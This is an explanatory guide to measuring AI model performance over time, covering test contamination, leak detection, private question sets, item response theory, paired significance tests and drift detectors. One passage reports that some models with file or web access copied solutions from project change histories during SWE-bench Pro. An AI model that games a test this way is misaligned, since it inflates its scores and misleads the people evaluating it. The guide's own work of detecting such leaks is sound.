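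Filtering training text for quality can make a leak worse. Developers often use a program to score documents and keep only the best, and test questions tend to look like good text. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, examined several such filters. With one of them, keeping the top 5% of documents would make a leaked item about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training text.

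Private questions can leak too, if a provider stores its customers' queries and later trains on them. A test can also influence a model that has never trained on its questions. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has tuned the model to the test. Our user would do the same if she kept rewriting her instructions until her score on the 100 questions improved. That score would then overstate how well the system does on her other questions.

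Systems with access to files or the web can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

If a question has a faulty answer key and its answer has leaked, a correct response mainly shows that the model has seen the answer. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1.

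*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked answers can raise a model's score. Singh invented 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Two copies of a model were each trained on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one copy that had been trained on its answer and one that had not. The unexposed copies scored about 25%, which is chance. Across two models and two programming languages, the exposed copies scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, though each fact had appeared 64 times in their training. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, so rephrasing a leaked question does not remove the advantage.

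### How to detect a leak

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Its new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

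Such a comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues tested in several ways. People asked to pick out the one new problem from a group with four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, averaged 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two models released before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

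Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. They may still have seen GSM8k, since a model that can solve a problem anyway gains little from having memorised the answer. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

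*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 older public models on original questions and again on reworded ones. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method could detect large leaks, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded ones.

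The result still depends on the assumption that rewording removes the advantage of exposure, and Singh's experiment gives some reason to doubt that. In one of its four combinations of model and language, exposure added 7.2 points on the original tasks and 7.5 on the reworded ones, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leak. Xiao and Cheng partly answer this objection with a second check on newly written questions, where the correlation was 0.972.

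Even if they are right about rankings, that offers little reassurance to our user, who is comparing a system with its own past. A leak that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking intact, but if only the newer version has trained on her questions, the leak raises only the newer score.

Another method is to mark the test in advance with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the test's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on something that contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, that reproduced the string from BIG-bench, an early collection of tests. This is weak evidence that they trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing.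 According to the same post, Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and removes test questions by other means. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method fails if a developer wants to train on the test to raise its model's scores.

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, can't have been in those data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4's performance on medium and hard problems fell sharply for problems published after its cutoff, though newer problems may be harder. The protection is temporary, because the next version of the model will have a later cutoff. Xiao and Cheng tried sorting 12 models by whether each of 11 tests had come out before their cutoff. For nine of the tests, no model had an early enough cutoff to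 serve as a clean comparison.

Statistical detectors examine a model's output for signs that it was trained on a test, but they have trouble with models that reason before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that almost all existing detectors did little better than guessing when a reasoning model had been trained on test questions together with written-out solutions. A clean result from such a detector is therefore little evidence that a reasoning model has not been trained on the test.

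### What a private set protects against

If our user never publishes her questions, they can't reach a model through the public web, and no developer can tune a model to them by accident. But every run sends all 100 questions to the provider. Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk with GSM1k. They believed providers typically don't train on data sent through an API, but held back a few finished problems in case they were wrong. Epoch tested one DeepSeek model through another company's servers to keep its problems from DeepSeek.

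A company may also have access to a private set used to test its models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI holds 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 (25%) and 11 of the other 20 (55%). A leak should have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there are too few problems to rule out a modest leak.

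Our user could write 130 questions and choose 30 at random to withhold from every model. If she later suspects that the other 100 have leaked, she can ask the reserved questions and compare the two scores. A much lower score on the reserved questions would support her suspicion. She can use each reserved question for this check only once, since asking it reveals it to the provider.

An evaluator should also be careful about who receives the answers. A provider that logs her questions gets the answers too if she corrects the system in the same session. If she uses another language model as the grader, she sends both questions and answers to that model's provider.

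### Too easy or too hard

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates good systems. FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in little more than a year, although its problems can take experts weeks. The best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. GPT-6 Astra achieved the 97.6% score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

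The first and last scores come from different editions. Epoch later corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If no model could have passed any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%. The early scores are therefore probably somewhat too low, but the corrections account for only a small part of the rise. On the new edition, a score of 97.6% means failing one of 41 unpublished problems, so a better model could solve only one more.

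A test can also be too hard to show progress. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A system could improve a great deal before its score on these problems moved. The problems have no answer key in the usual sense. Instead, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

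For our user, the right difficulty depends on what she wants to detect. She can't detect a decline with items that the system always fails, or an improvement with items that it always gets right. A starting score of 84% leaves room for both, though how well the set detects small changes depends on how many answers are likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Resemblance to the intended use

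A public test may meet every other condition and still measure the wrong thing. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang complains that two of the three coding tests Google featured at the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro used programming contests and teaching exercises, while the third used bug fixes. Programmers ask models for much more than that. ezyang proposes collecting tasks from one's own work, following Nicholas Carlini, who had turned his conversations with language models into nearly 100 automatic tests.

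ezyang adds a task only if a leading model has failed it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to switch to a new model, but it's a poor one for detecting decline. A set made up of failures starts with a score near zero and has little room to fall. Our user needs questions that the system currently answers well, too.

She could draw questions at random from her past conversations, in proportion to how often she asks about tax, medical leaflets and letters, and then look up the answers. If she starts from facts she already knows, she may end up testing trivia such as capital cities. Some of her requests, such as translating a letter, have no single right answer. She can turn those into questions that do, for example by asking for the letter's reply deadline.

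### Replacing items without losing the comparison

Scores on even a carefully chosen set of questions gradually lose their meaning if the set never changes, because answers expire, questions leak and models improve. But if the user replaces questions, a change in the score may come from the new questions rather than the model. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two public tests that Singh mentions, replace questions and keep adding recent ones to limit leaks.

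When a question set changes, the simplest way to compare results is to test the same version of the model on both the old and new sets. Epoch did something like this after correcting FrontierMath, when it tested some earlier models on the new edition. If the provider has withdrawn the old version of the model, the user can link the sets through questions that appear in both.

Suppose an evaluator keeps 40 of her 100 questions and replaces the other 60. In March, the system answered 84 of the original questions correctly, including 30 of the 40 she kept and 54 of the 60 she later replaced. In September, a new version answers 70 correctly, including 34 of the 40 shared questions and 36 of the 60 new ones. The total has fallen by 14 points, but the system did better on the only questions that both versions answered.

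Item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around tests for people, turns this observation into an estimate. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Turned round, the formula gives the gap between ability and difficulty from an observed share p of right answers:

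θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so she can set the difficulty of the shared items to 0. For simplicity, she can also treat all the items within a group as equally hard. The March version got 75% of the shared items right, so its ability is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. The September version got 85%, which gives 1.73. The September version got 60% of the new items right, and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so their difficulty is 1.73 − 0.41 = 1.33 (calculated from unrounded values). The March version got 90% of the retired items right, and ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, so their difficulty is 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10.

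She can now estimate how each version would have done on the items it wasn't tested on. The September version would have got 94% of the retired items right, or about 57 of the 60. The March version would have got 44% of the new ones right, or about 27.

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 84 | about 57 (estimated) |
| September version | about 91 (estimated) | 70 |

The September version is better on either set. The apparent fall came entirely from the harder questions. However, the whole estimate is based on a gain of four answers among the 40 shared items, which could be luck.

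The four extra answers could also come from a leak. Xiao and Cheng describe contamination as a failure of this kind of link, because the method assumes that two systems of equal ability are equally likely to answer each shared item correctly. If the September version got the four extra items right because it had trained on them, its real ability is still 1.10. The new items then have a difficulty of 0.69, and its estimated score on the old set drops from 91 to 84, which means no improvement. The standard precaution is to look for shared items on which one system does unexpectedly well for its ability, remove them and estimate everything again. With only 40 shared items, she can't remove many.

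Estimating a separate difficulty for every item takes far more data than one system can supply, because a single right or wrong answer is very weak evidence of how hard a question is. Xiao and Cheng used the answers of 47 models to 3,691 items. They found that ranking the models by plain accuracy gave the same correlation between original and reworded questions, 0.997, as ranking them with estimated difficulties. Estimating difficulty adds little when every system answers the same items, but becomes useful when systems answer different ones.

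Two sets with no items in common can still be linked through models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 tests, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. They fixed the scale by giving one old test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder test, the same gap in capability could produce a much larger difference in scores.

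The method needs enough models with results on several of the tests, and Ho and colleagues excluded any model with results on three or fewer. They think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. It also reduces each model to one number, which hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images.

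The formula also uses average scores, so it can't identify a leaked or faulty item. Our user can look for such items because she has the mark for every question. If she tests several other models on both her old and new sets on the same day, she also gets a second estimate of how much harder the new questions are. That estimate doesn't depend on her 40 shared items staying secret from a single provider.

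## Telling a real change from noise

When our user's count drops from 84 to 79, she needs to know how often an unchanged system would produce a drop that large. The count depends partly on which questions were picked. The same system might have scored 80 or 88 on a different 100 questions from her past conversations. The count also varies from week to week because answers are sampled randomly, and because small numerical differences in the computation can change an answer even at temperature 0.

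Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured the numerical part of this noise in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six public tests, then ran exactly the same command again. In the second run, 163 answers flipped from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, 1.3% of answers in total. All but three of these flips were in one set of hard mathematics problems, probably because a long written answer gives a tiny numerical difference more chances to change a token.

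Using different chips, fewer chips or different serving software raised the share of flips to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points in these tests, because the losses and gains nearly cancelled. Models that reason at length can vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found accuracy differences of up to 9% from numerical causes alone.

### The standard error of a score

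The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy p measured on N items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run score about 95% of the time. With 50 items and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, so the 95% interval extends almost 14 percentage points in each direction. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items.

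Marginlab, a website that tracks Claude Code, runs 50 programming tasks a day, so a single day's score can reveal only a large drop. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab's description of itself as a third party with no ties to the companies that make the leading models. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports Marginlab's own figures for how large a change must be to count as statistically significant: about 13.8 points on 50 tasks, 4.8 points on 350 tasks (a week of runs), and 2.3 points on 1,400 tasks.

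The monthly figures are more useful. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, forum user qwesr123 pointed out that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. That exceeds the 2.3-point threshold. It also exceeds the 3.3-point threshold that would apply if the earlier score came from a month of runs too, since the difference between two equally noisy scores is √2 times as noisy as either one.

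If the 1,400 results come from 28 attempts at the same 50 tasks, rather than from 1,400 different tasks, such a drop would be good evidence that Claude Code had become worse at those 50 tasks but weaker evidence about programming in general. Repeating the tasks averages out random variation in the answers, but not variation due to the choice of tasks.

We can separate the two kinds of luck. The earlier system averaged 80 out of 100, getting ten items right half the time and never varying on the other 90. The formula gives a standard error of 4 points, most of which comes from the choice of items. If our user asks the same 100 items every week, that choice is fixed, and only the ten uncertain items can move the score by chance. The standard error is then √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6 points.

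Published margins of error don't always include both kinds. AI Stupid Level, another independent tracker, calculates its margins from how much a model's score varies between runs of the same tests. Its *Claude Opus 5* gave that model a score of 94 ± 2.3 out of 100 in November 2026. The tests are seven coding tasks, four long working sessions and nine tasks with software tools. The 2.3-point margin is therefore suitable for judging whether the model has changed on those 20 tasks, but it would be far too narrow for judging how well the model codes in general.

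### Comparing the runs item by item

Suppose an evaluator has 500 items. In March the system gets 300 right, or 60%, and in April it gets 284, or 56.8%. Accuracy has fallen by 3.2 points. Her records for each item show more than the totals do:

| | Right in April | Wrong in April |
|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 267 | 33 |
| Wrong in March | 17 | 183 |

The 267 items that were right both times and the 183 that were wrong both times don't affect the change in accuracy. If b items went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by (b − c) / N, here (33 − 17) / 500.

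If the system hasn't changed, an item that flips is as likely to be a loss as a gain. This is true whatever the item's difficulty. An item that the system gets right 70% of the time has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 of being right in March and wrong in April, and 0.3 × 0.7 of the reverse. The 50 flips should therefore behave like 50 tosses of a fair coin, and the evaluator only has to ask how often a fair coin gives 33 heads or more:

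p-value = Σ_k C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, and here it is 0.016. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but that threshold is only a convention.

If the evaluator had treated the two runs as independent samples and added their separate standard errors, she would have found a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference. A fall of 3.2 points would then have had a p-value of 0.15 and looked unremarkable. That calculation counts the chance variation from the choice of items twice, but this variation cancels because both runs used the same items. The standard error of the paired difference is √(b + c) / N, or 1.4 points.

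Quinn McNemar introduced this comparison in 1947, using an approximation for the coin-toss probability. Kübler and colleagues use the exact probability and test only for declines, so theirs is an exact one-sided McNemar test. An evaluator who would also report an improvement should double the p-value, to 0.033 in this example. If she chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which way the score moved, she will raise false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

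Our user can now judge the fall from 84 to 79 correct answers, if she kept her marks for each question. If five answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the p-value is 0.03. Fifteen losses and ten gains produce the same totals, but the p-value is 0.21, which is little evidence of a decline. If four or fewer answers changed, the result can't reach the 5% level, because even four losses out of four have a probability of 1 in 16.

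The coin tosses also have to be independent, which is another reason to start a new session for each question. In a shared session, an early mistake may cause later ones, and the test would count each as separate evidence.

### Small losses in large tests

Kübler and colleagues developed their test for companies that compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by storing numbers with less precision. Compression can make answers worse, and an evaluator can't see from outside that it has happened. The researchers compared 13 compressed variants with the originals. The table shows three of the variants alongside the plain rerun. "8-bit weights" means storing the model's own numbers less precisely, and "8-bit cache" means doing the same for its working record of the preceding text.

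| | Lost | Gained | Share flipped | Fall in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The second and third rows have almost the same share of flips, but only the third shows a decline. Earlier researchers had proposed counting a model as worse if more than 5% of its answers flipped, or if its accuracy fell by more than 2 points. The 5% rule would have flagged the harmless variant in the second row, and the 2-point rule would have missed the damaged one in the third.

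The last row is the basis for the claim that the test can detect drops as small as 0.3%. The claim in the paper's abstract that such drops can be "confidently" attributed to real degradation is a little strong. The p-value of 0.025 comes from pooling all the questions, and another of the researchers' methods gave 0.076. Even if none of the 13 compressed variants were worse, there would be about an even chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The 0.79-point drop in the third row is much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a drop that large about once in 60,000 tries.

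Pooling also works badly if the decline is confined to one subject. Suppose our user has a larger set of tax, leaflet and letter questions, and the flips are as follows:

| | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 14 | 3 |
| Medical leaflets | 6 | 7 |
| Letters | 5 | 6 |
| All | 25 | 16 |

The pooled p-value is 0.11. The p-value for tax alone is 0.006, but she chose tax because it looked worst, so she must correct for having had three subjects to choose from. Multiplying by three gives 0.019, which is still significant. Kübler and colleagues make this correction more precisely by simulation. They toss a fair coin for every flip in every group, record the most extreme group, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces one as extreme as the real one. In their simulated tests, pooling was best at detecting a general decline, and this method was best at detecting a decline in one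 group. A third method, which combines the separate p-values, ranked between them in both cases.

### Items that rarely flip

Only flips affect the test, so running items that never flip costs money without helping to detect a change. If the evaluator with 500 items had run only the 50 that flipped, her p-value would still have been 0.016. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip.

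To find the questions most likely to flip between right and wrong, researchers ran Llama 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large question set, at a temperature of 0.3. They removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which made up almost half the set. When they tested two compressed variants of the model, the remaining questions contained 86% of the flips for one and 89% for the other.

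Keeping only the uncertain items has drawbacks. In the example with 75 safe items, 15 hopeless ones and ten uncertain ones, our user's score would fall from 80% to 50% without any change in the system, so it would no longer show how good the system is. The trimmed set also has a different mix of difficulty, so its calibration figures can't be compared with the old ones. And the discarded items still produced 11% to 14% of the flips. They include items that the original model got right ten times out of ten, and she would particularly want to notice a fault that made the system fail such items. She could run the trimmed set every week and the full set once a month.

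### How many items are enough

The probability that a test detects a real drop of a given size is called its power. Kübler and colleagues derive a formula for the power of the paired test, and solving it for the number of items gives

N = f × (z_α + z_β)² / δ²

where f is the share of items that flip and δ is the drop in accuracy. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, and for a power of 80%, z_β is 0.842. If 10% of the items flip and the evaluator wants to detect a 2-point drop, she needs 0.10 × 2.487² / 0.02², or about 1,550 items. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

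| Share of items that flip | 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 | 190 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 1,550 | 390 |
| 20% | 12,370 | 3,090 | 770 |

Detecting a drop of a given size takes more items when a system's answers vary more, because the drop is harder to distinguish from the flips. Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of items needed to detect a 0.2-point drop can't be calculated without knowing the flip rate. Our user can estimate her system's flip rate by running the set twice on the same day.

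With 100 items and a flip rate of 10%, the smallest drop she can expect to detect 80% of the time is about 8 points, so she will usually miss a real fall from 84% to 80%. If she treated her two runs as independent, detecting a 2-point drop at an accuracy of 60% would take about 7,400 items in each run instead of 1,550.

### Asking each item several times

If she can't find more good questions, she can ask the existing ones repeatedly. In the example with ten uncertain questions, asking every question five times and averaging the results reduces the random week-to week variation from 1.6 points to 0.7.

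However, she must not count the 500 replies as 500 items. Suppose she finds five losses and two gains at temperature 0, which gives a p-value of 0.23. If the replies never vary, ten repetitions will produce 50 losses and 20 gains, and the same calculation will give a p-value below 0.001, although she has learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues recommend first averaging the repeated marks for each item to get one score between 0 and 1, then comparing those scores between runs.

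AI Stupid Level runs each coding task seven times and takes the median instead of the average. For a question marked simply right or wrong, the median of seven is a majority vote. This keeps one unlucky attempt from affecting the result, but it can also hide part of a real decline. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 70%, the average would show the full 20-point drop, but the chance that the majority is right falls only from 99.7% to 87%.

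### Testing a change in calibration

The coin-toss test works only on right-or-wrong marks, so it can't show whether stated confidence has become less reliable. To check that, she can compare each item's squared gap between confidence and outcome, the quantity the Brier score averages, between the two occasions. In the earlier calibration example, accuracy stayed at 74% while the system's stated confidence changed from either 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.95 every time. Suppose the same 74 answers were right on both occasions.

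| Items | Squared gap, first run | Squared gap, a month later | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 right, stated 0.9 at first | 0.01 | 0.0025 | −0.48 |
| 16 wrong, stated 0.9 at first | 0.81 | 0.9025 | +1.48 |
| 10 right, stated 0.6 at first | 0.16 | 0.0025 | −1.58 |
| 10 wrong, stated 0.6 at first | 0.36 | 0.9025 | +5.43 |

The changes add up to 4.85, so the Brier score has risen by 0.0485. McNemar's test can't detect this rise because it uses only items whose answers changed between correct and incorrect, and none did.

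A permutation test shows whether luck could explain the rise. If the system hasn't changed, each item's two results could just as easily have been swapped between the runs. A computer can therefore randomly keep or reverse the sign of each item's change, add up the changes, and repeat this 10,000 times. In this example, only about 0.3% of the random totals are as large as 4.85, so luck is a poor explanation. Kübler and colleagues use this procedure for any score that isn't simply right or wrong. When they calculate the p-value, they add one to both the number of random totals at least as large as the real one and the number of repetitions, so that the p-value can never be zero.

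They also show that simplifying such scores can weaken the evidence of a change. On a test that measures how closely a reply's wording matches accepted answers, one compressed model's average fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014 on the original scores, but 0.047 when they first converted every score to right or wrong.

A bootstrap gives a range for the size of the change. The computer draws 100 items at random from her 100, allowing repeats and keeping both runs' results for each item together, then calculates the change in the Brier score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the range. Here the range is about 0.02 to 0.08, so the confidence has become less useful, but 100 items are too few to measure precisely how much.

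A change in the Brier score may also come from a change in accuracy. If some items have gone from right to wrong or the reverse, the evaluator can apply the same bootstrap to expected calibration error (ECE) or AUROC, recalculating them for every draw. Small samples inflate ECE, but the inflation is similar in both runs if the confidence bands contain similar numbers of answers, so it mostly cancels in the difference.

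### Looking again every week

All these tests assume that the user runs only one test. If the system never changes and she runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79. After a year of weekly tests, it is 0.93.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown drew a 90% confidence interval around each day's score. Even if neither program changed, about nine or ten of each program's 95 intervals would miss its true pass rate. Someone who picked the worst day and called it significant would probably be describing one of those misses.

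A simple threshold has a similar problem. Until 13 September 2026, AI Stupid Level reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average on two short hourly tests fell by 10%, without testing whether the drop was statistically significant. The site has retracted all 446 incidents this rule produced, according to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.0017. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes real declines harder to detect. The evaluator who needed 1,550 items would now need about 3,570. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* reports that the correction reduced false alarms in five methods that compare incoming data with older data, but often made them worse at detecting real changes.

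Our user could also be misled if she compares every Monday's score with her first run. If the system's long-run score is 80 but her first run happened to score 84, later weeks will tend to look like a decline even if the system hasn't changed. She should use the average of several runs as her baseline.

A control chart, a tool from factory inspection, limits the false alarms that come from repeated checks by flagging only large changes. The user plots the weekly scores, draws a line at their normal average, and adds limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation here is the typical distance of a weekly score from the average. If the system hasn't changed, a score will fall below the lower limit about once in 740 weeks. However, because the user checks each week's score separately, a lasting drop of one standard deviation in the true score will take 44 weeks on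 average to detect.

### Adding up small declines

A cumulative-sum detector detects persistent declines sooner because it accumulates evidence across runs. It keeps a running total that rises when a score is below the normal level and falls when a score is above it. Random ups and downs mostly cancel, while a lasting decline keeps raising the total.

The Page-Hinkley test is a version that learns the normal level as it goes. CapyMOA's *PageHinkley*, the documentation of a software library, traces it to an article on factory inspection that Page published in 1954. In AI Stupid Level's version, scores run from 0 to 1 and the total changes every day by

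m_t = m_(t−1) + (average so far − today's score − 0.01)

The 0.01 is a tolerance, which makes the total drift downwards as long as nothing happens. The detector raises an alarm when the total is more than 0.30 above its lowest point so far. Suppose a system scores exactly 0.84 for 20 days. The total falls by 0.01 each day and reaches its lowest point on day 20. Then the scores become worse:

| Day | Score | Average so far | Added to the total | Height above lowest point |
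|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.78 | 0.837 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.835 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| 23 | 0.76 | 0.832 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.830 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.828 | 0.048 | 0.213 |
| 26 | 0.80 | 0.827 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 27 | 0.76 | 0.824 | 0.054 | 0.285 |
| 28 | 0.77 | 0.823 | 0.043 | 0.327 |

The alarm comes on day 28, after eight days of scores averaging about six points below normal. If the system's scores normally had a standard deviation of three points, the lower limit of a control chart would have been 0.75, and the scores would not have fallen below it on any of the eight days.

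After an alarm, AI Stupid Level's detector resets and calculates a new baseline from the scores that follow. The lower score then counts as normal, so anyone who missed the alarm and checks the detector later will see no warning.

The site tested its detector by adding drops of known size to artificial series of scores. Each cell shows the share of drops detected within 30 days and the median delay.

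| Standard deviation from day to day | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | one in about 180 days |

The site also says the detector will miss a lasting drop of about 2 points or less. These results come from the site's own simulations, and real scores may be messier than simulated ones, for instance if servers are busier on weekdays. But the site publishes the rule and all the constants, so others can repeat the work.

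False alarms also add up across models. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* lists 75 active detectors, three for each of 25 models. If each had a false alarm once in 4,400 days, the site would have one about every two months. Scores for tool use are noisier than the others, so their detectors use a stricter rule, which requires the total to exceed 0.50 and stay there for three daily runs. As a result, they catch a lasting 3-point decline within 30 days less than half the time. On 8 November 2026, none of the 75 detectors had an alarm, which is good evidence against recent large declines on those tests but weak evidence against small ones.

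To detect a sudden collapse faster, the site also asks every model two short questions each hour and compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the previous week. It reports an incident if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. The p-value alone would not be enough, because 168 independent hourly tests a week at that level would give a false alarm in four weeks out of five. The hourly tests overlap, so the real risk is lower, and the 12-point requirement lowers it further. When the site replayed its records with an artificial fall from 100 to 50, this method caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours.

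### Stopping at any time

An evaluator with 500 items may want to save money by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. If she recalculates an ordinary p-value after every item and stops when it falls below 0.05, she will raise far too many false alarms. Some tests remain valid however often she checks the results, and one of them works like a series of bets.

She starts with one imaginary dollar and asks the items in random order. At every flip, she bets 30% of her money that the item is a loss. She multiplies her money by 1.3 if it is a loss and by 0.7 if it is a gain. When the system hasn't changed, losses and gains are equally likely, so the bets are fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting amount. The evaluator can therefore stop and report a decline as soon as she has 20 dollars, with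 at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Twelve losses in a row would be enough, since 1.3¹² is about 23. The 33 losses and 17 gains from the earlier example would leave her with 1.3³³ × 0.7¹⁷, or about 13 dollars, which is not enough. The same result was significant under the ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.016, so being free to stop at any time requires more data. If losses and gains continued in the same proportion, she would need about 58 flips instead of 50.

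Our user's bets are fair only if she uses each item's pair of marks once, so she can't keep betting every Monday against the same first run. An item that happened to be right in that run can only change to wrong later. A lucky first run would therefore make her money grow even if the system hadn't changed. For her weekly series, a cumulative-sum detector with a baseline averaged over several runs is the better choice.

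## Whether the system being tested is still the same

A falling score may mean that the provider has replaced the model, but marking 100 answers is a slow and indirect way to find out. Our user can often detect a change without marking anything, because most changes affect the replies. She should first decide whether she wants to establish that the output distribution has changed, that the answers have changed, or that the answers have become worse.

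A system's output distribution is the probability of each reply it could give. If the system used to write "Canberra" and now usually writes "The capital is Canberra", its output distribution has changed, but its answer hasn't. If it used to date a 1920 treaty to 1918 and now dates it to 1921, its answer has changed, but its score stays the same because both answers are wrong. An evaluator can show that the distribution or the answers have changed by comparing replies from both rounds of testing. She needs an answer key only to show that the answers have become worse.

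Apart from chance, answers get worse only if the output distribution changes. The distribution can also change without making answers worse, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a test that checks only whether replies are correct can miss such a change.

### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very cheap test for whether a model's output distribution has changed. The test uses log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 have log probabilities of −0.69 and −3.0. Some APIs return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

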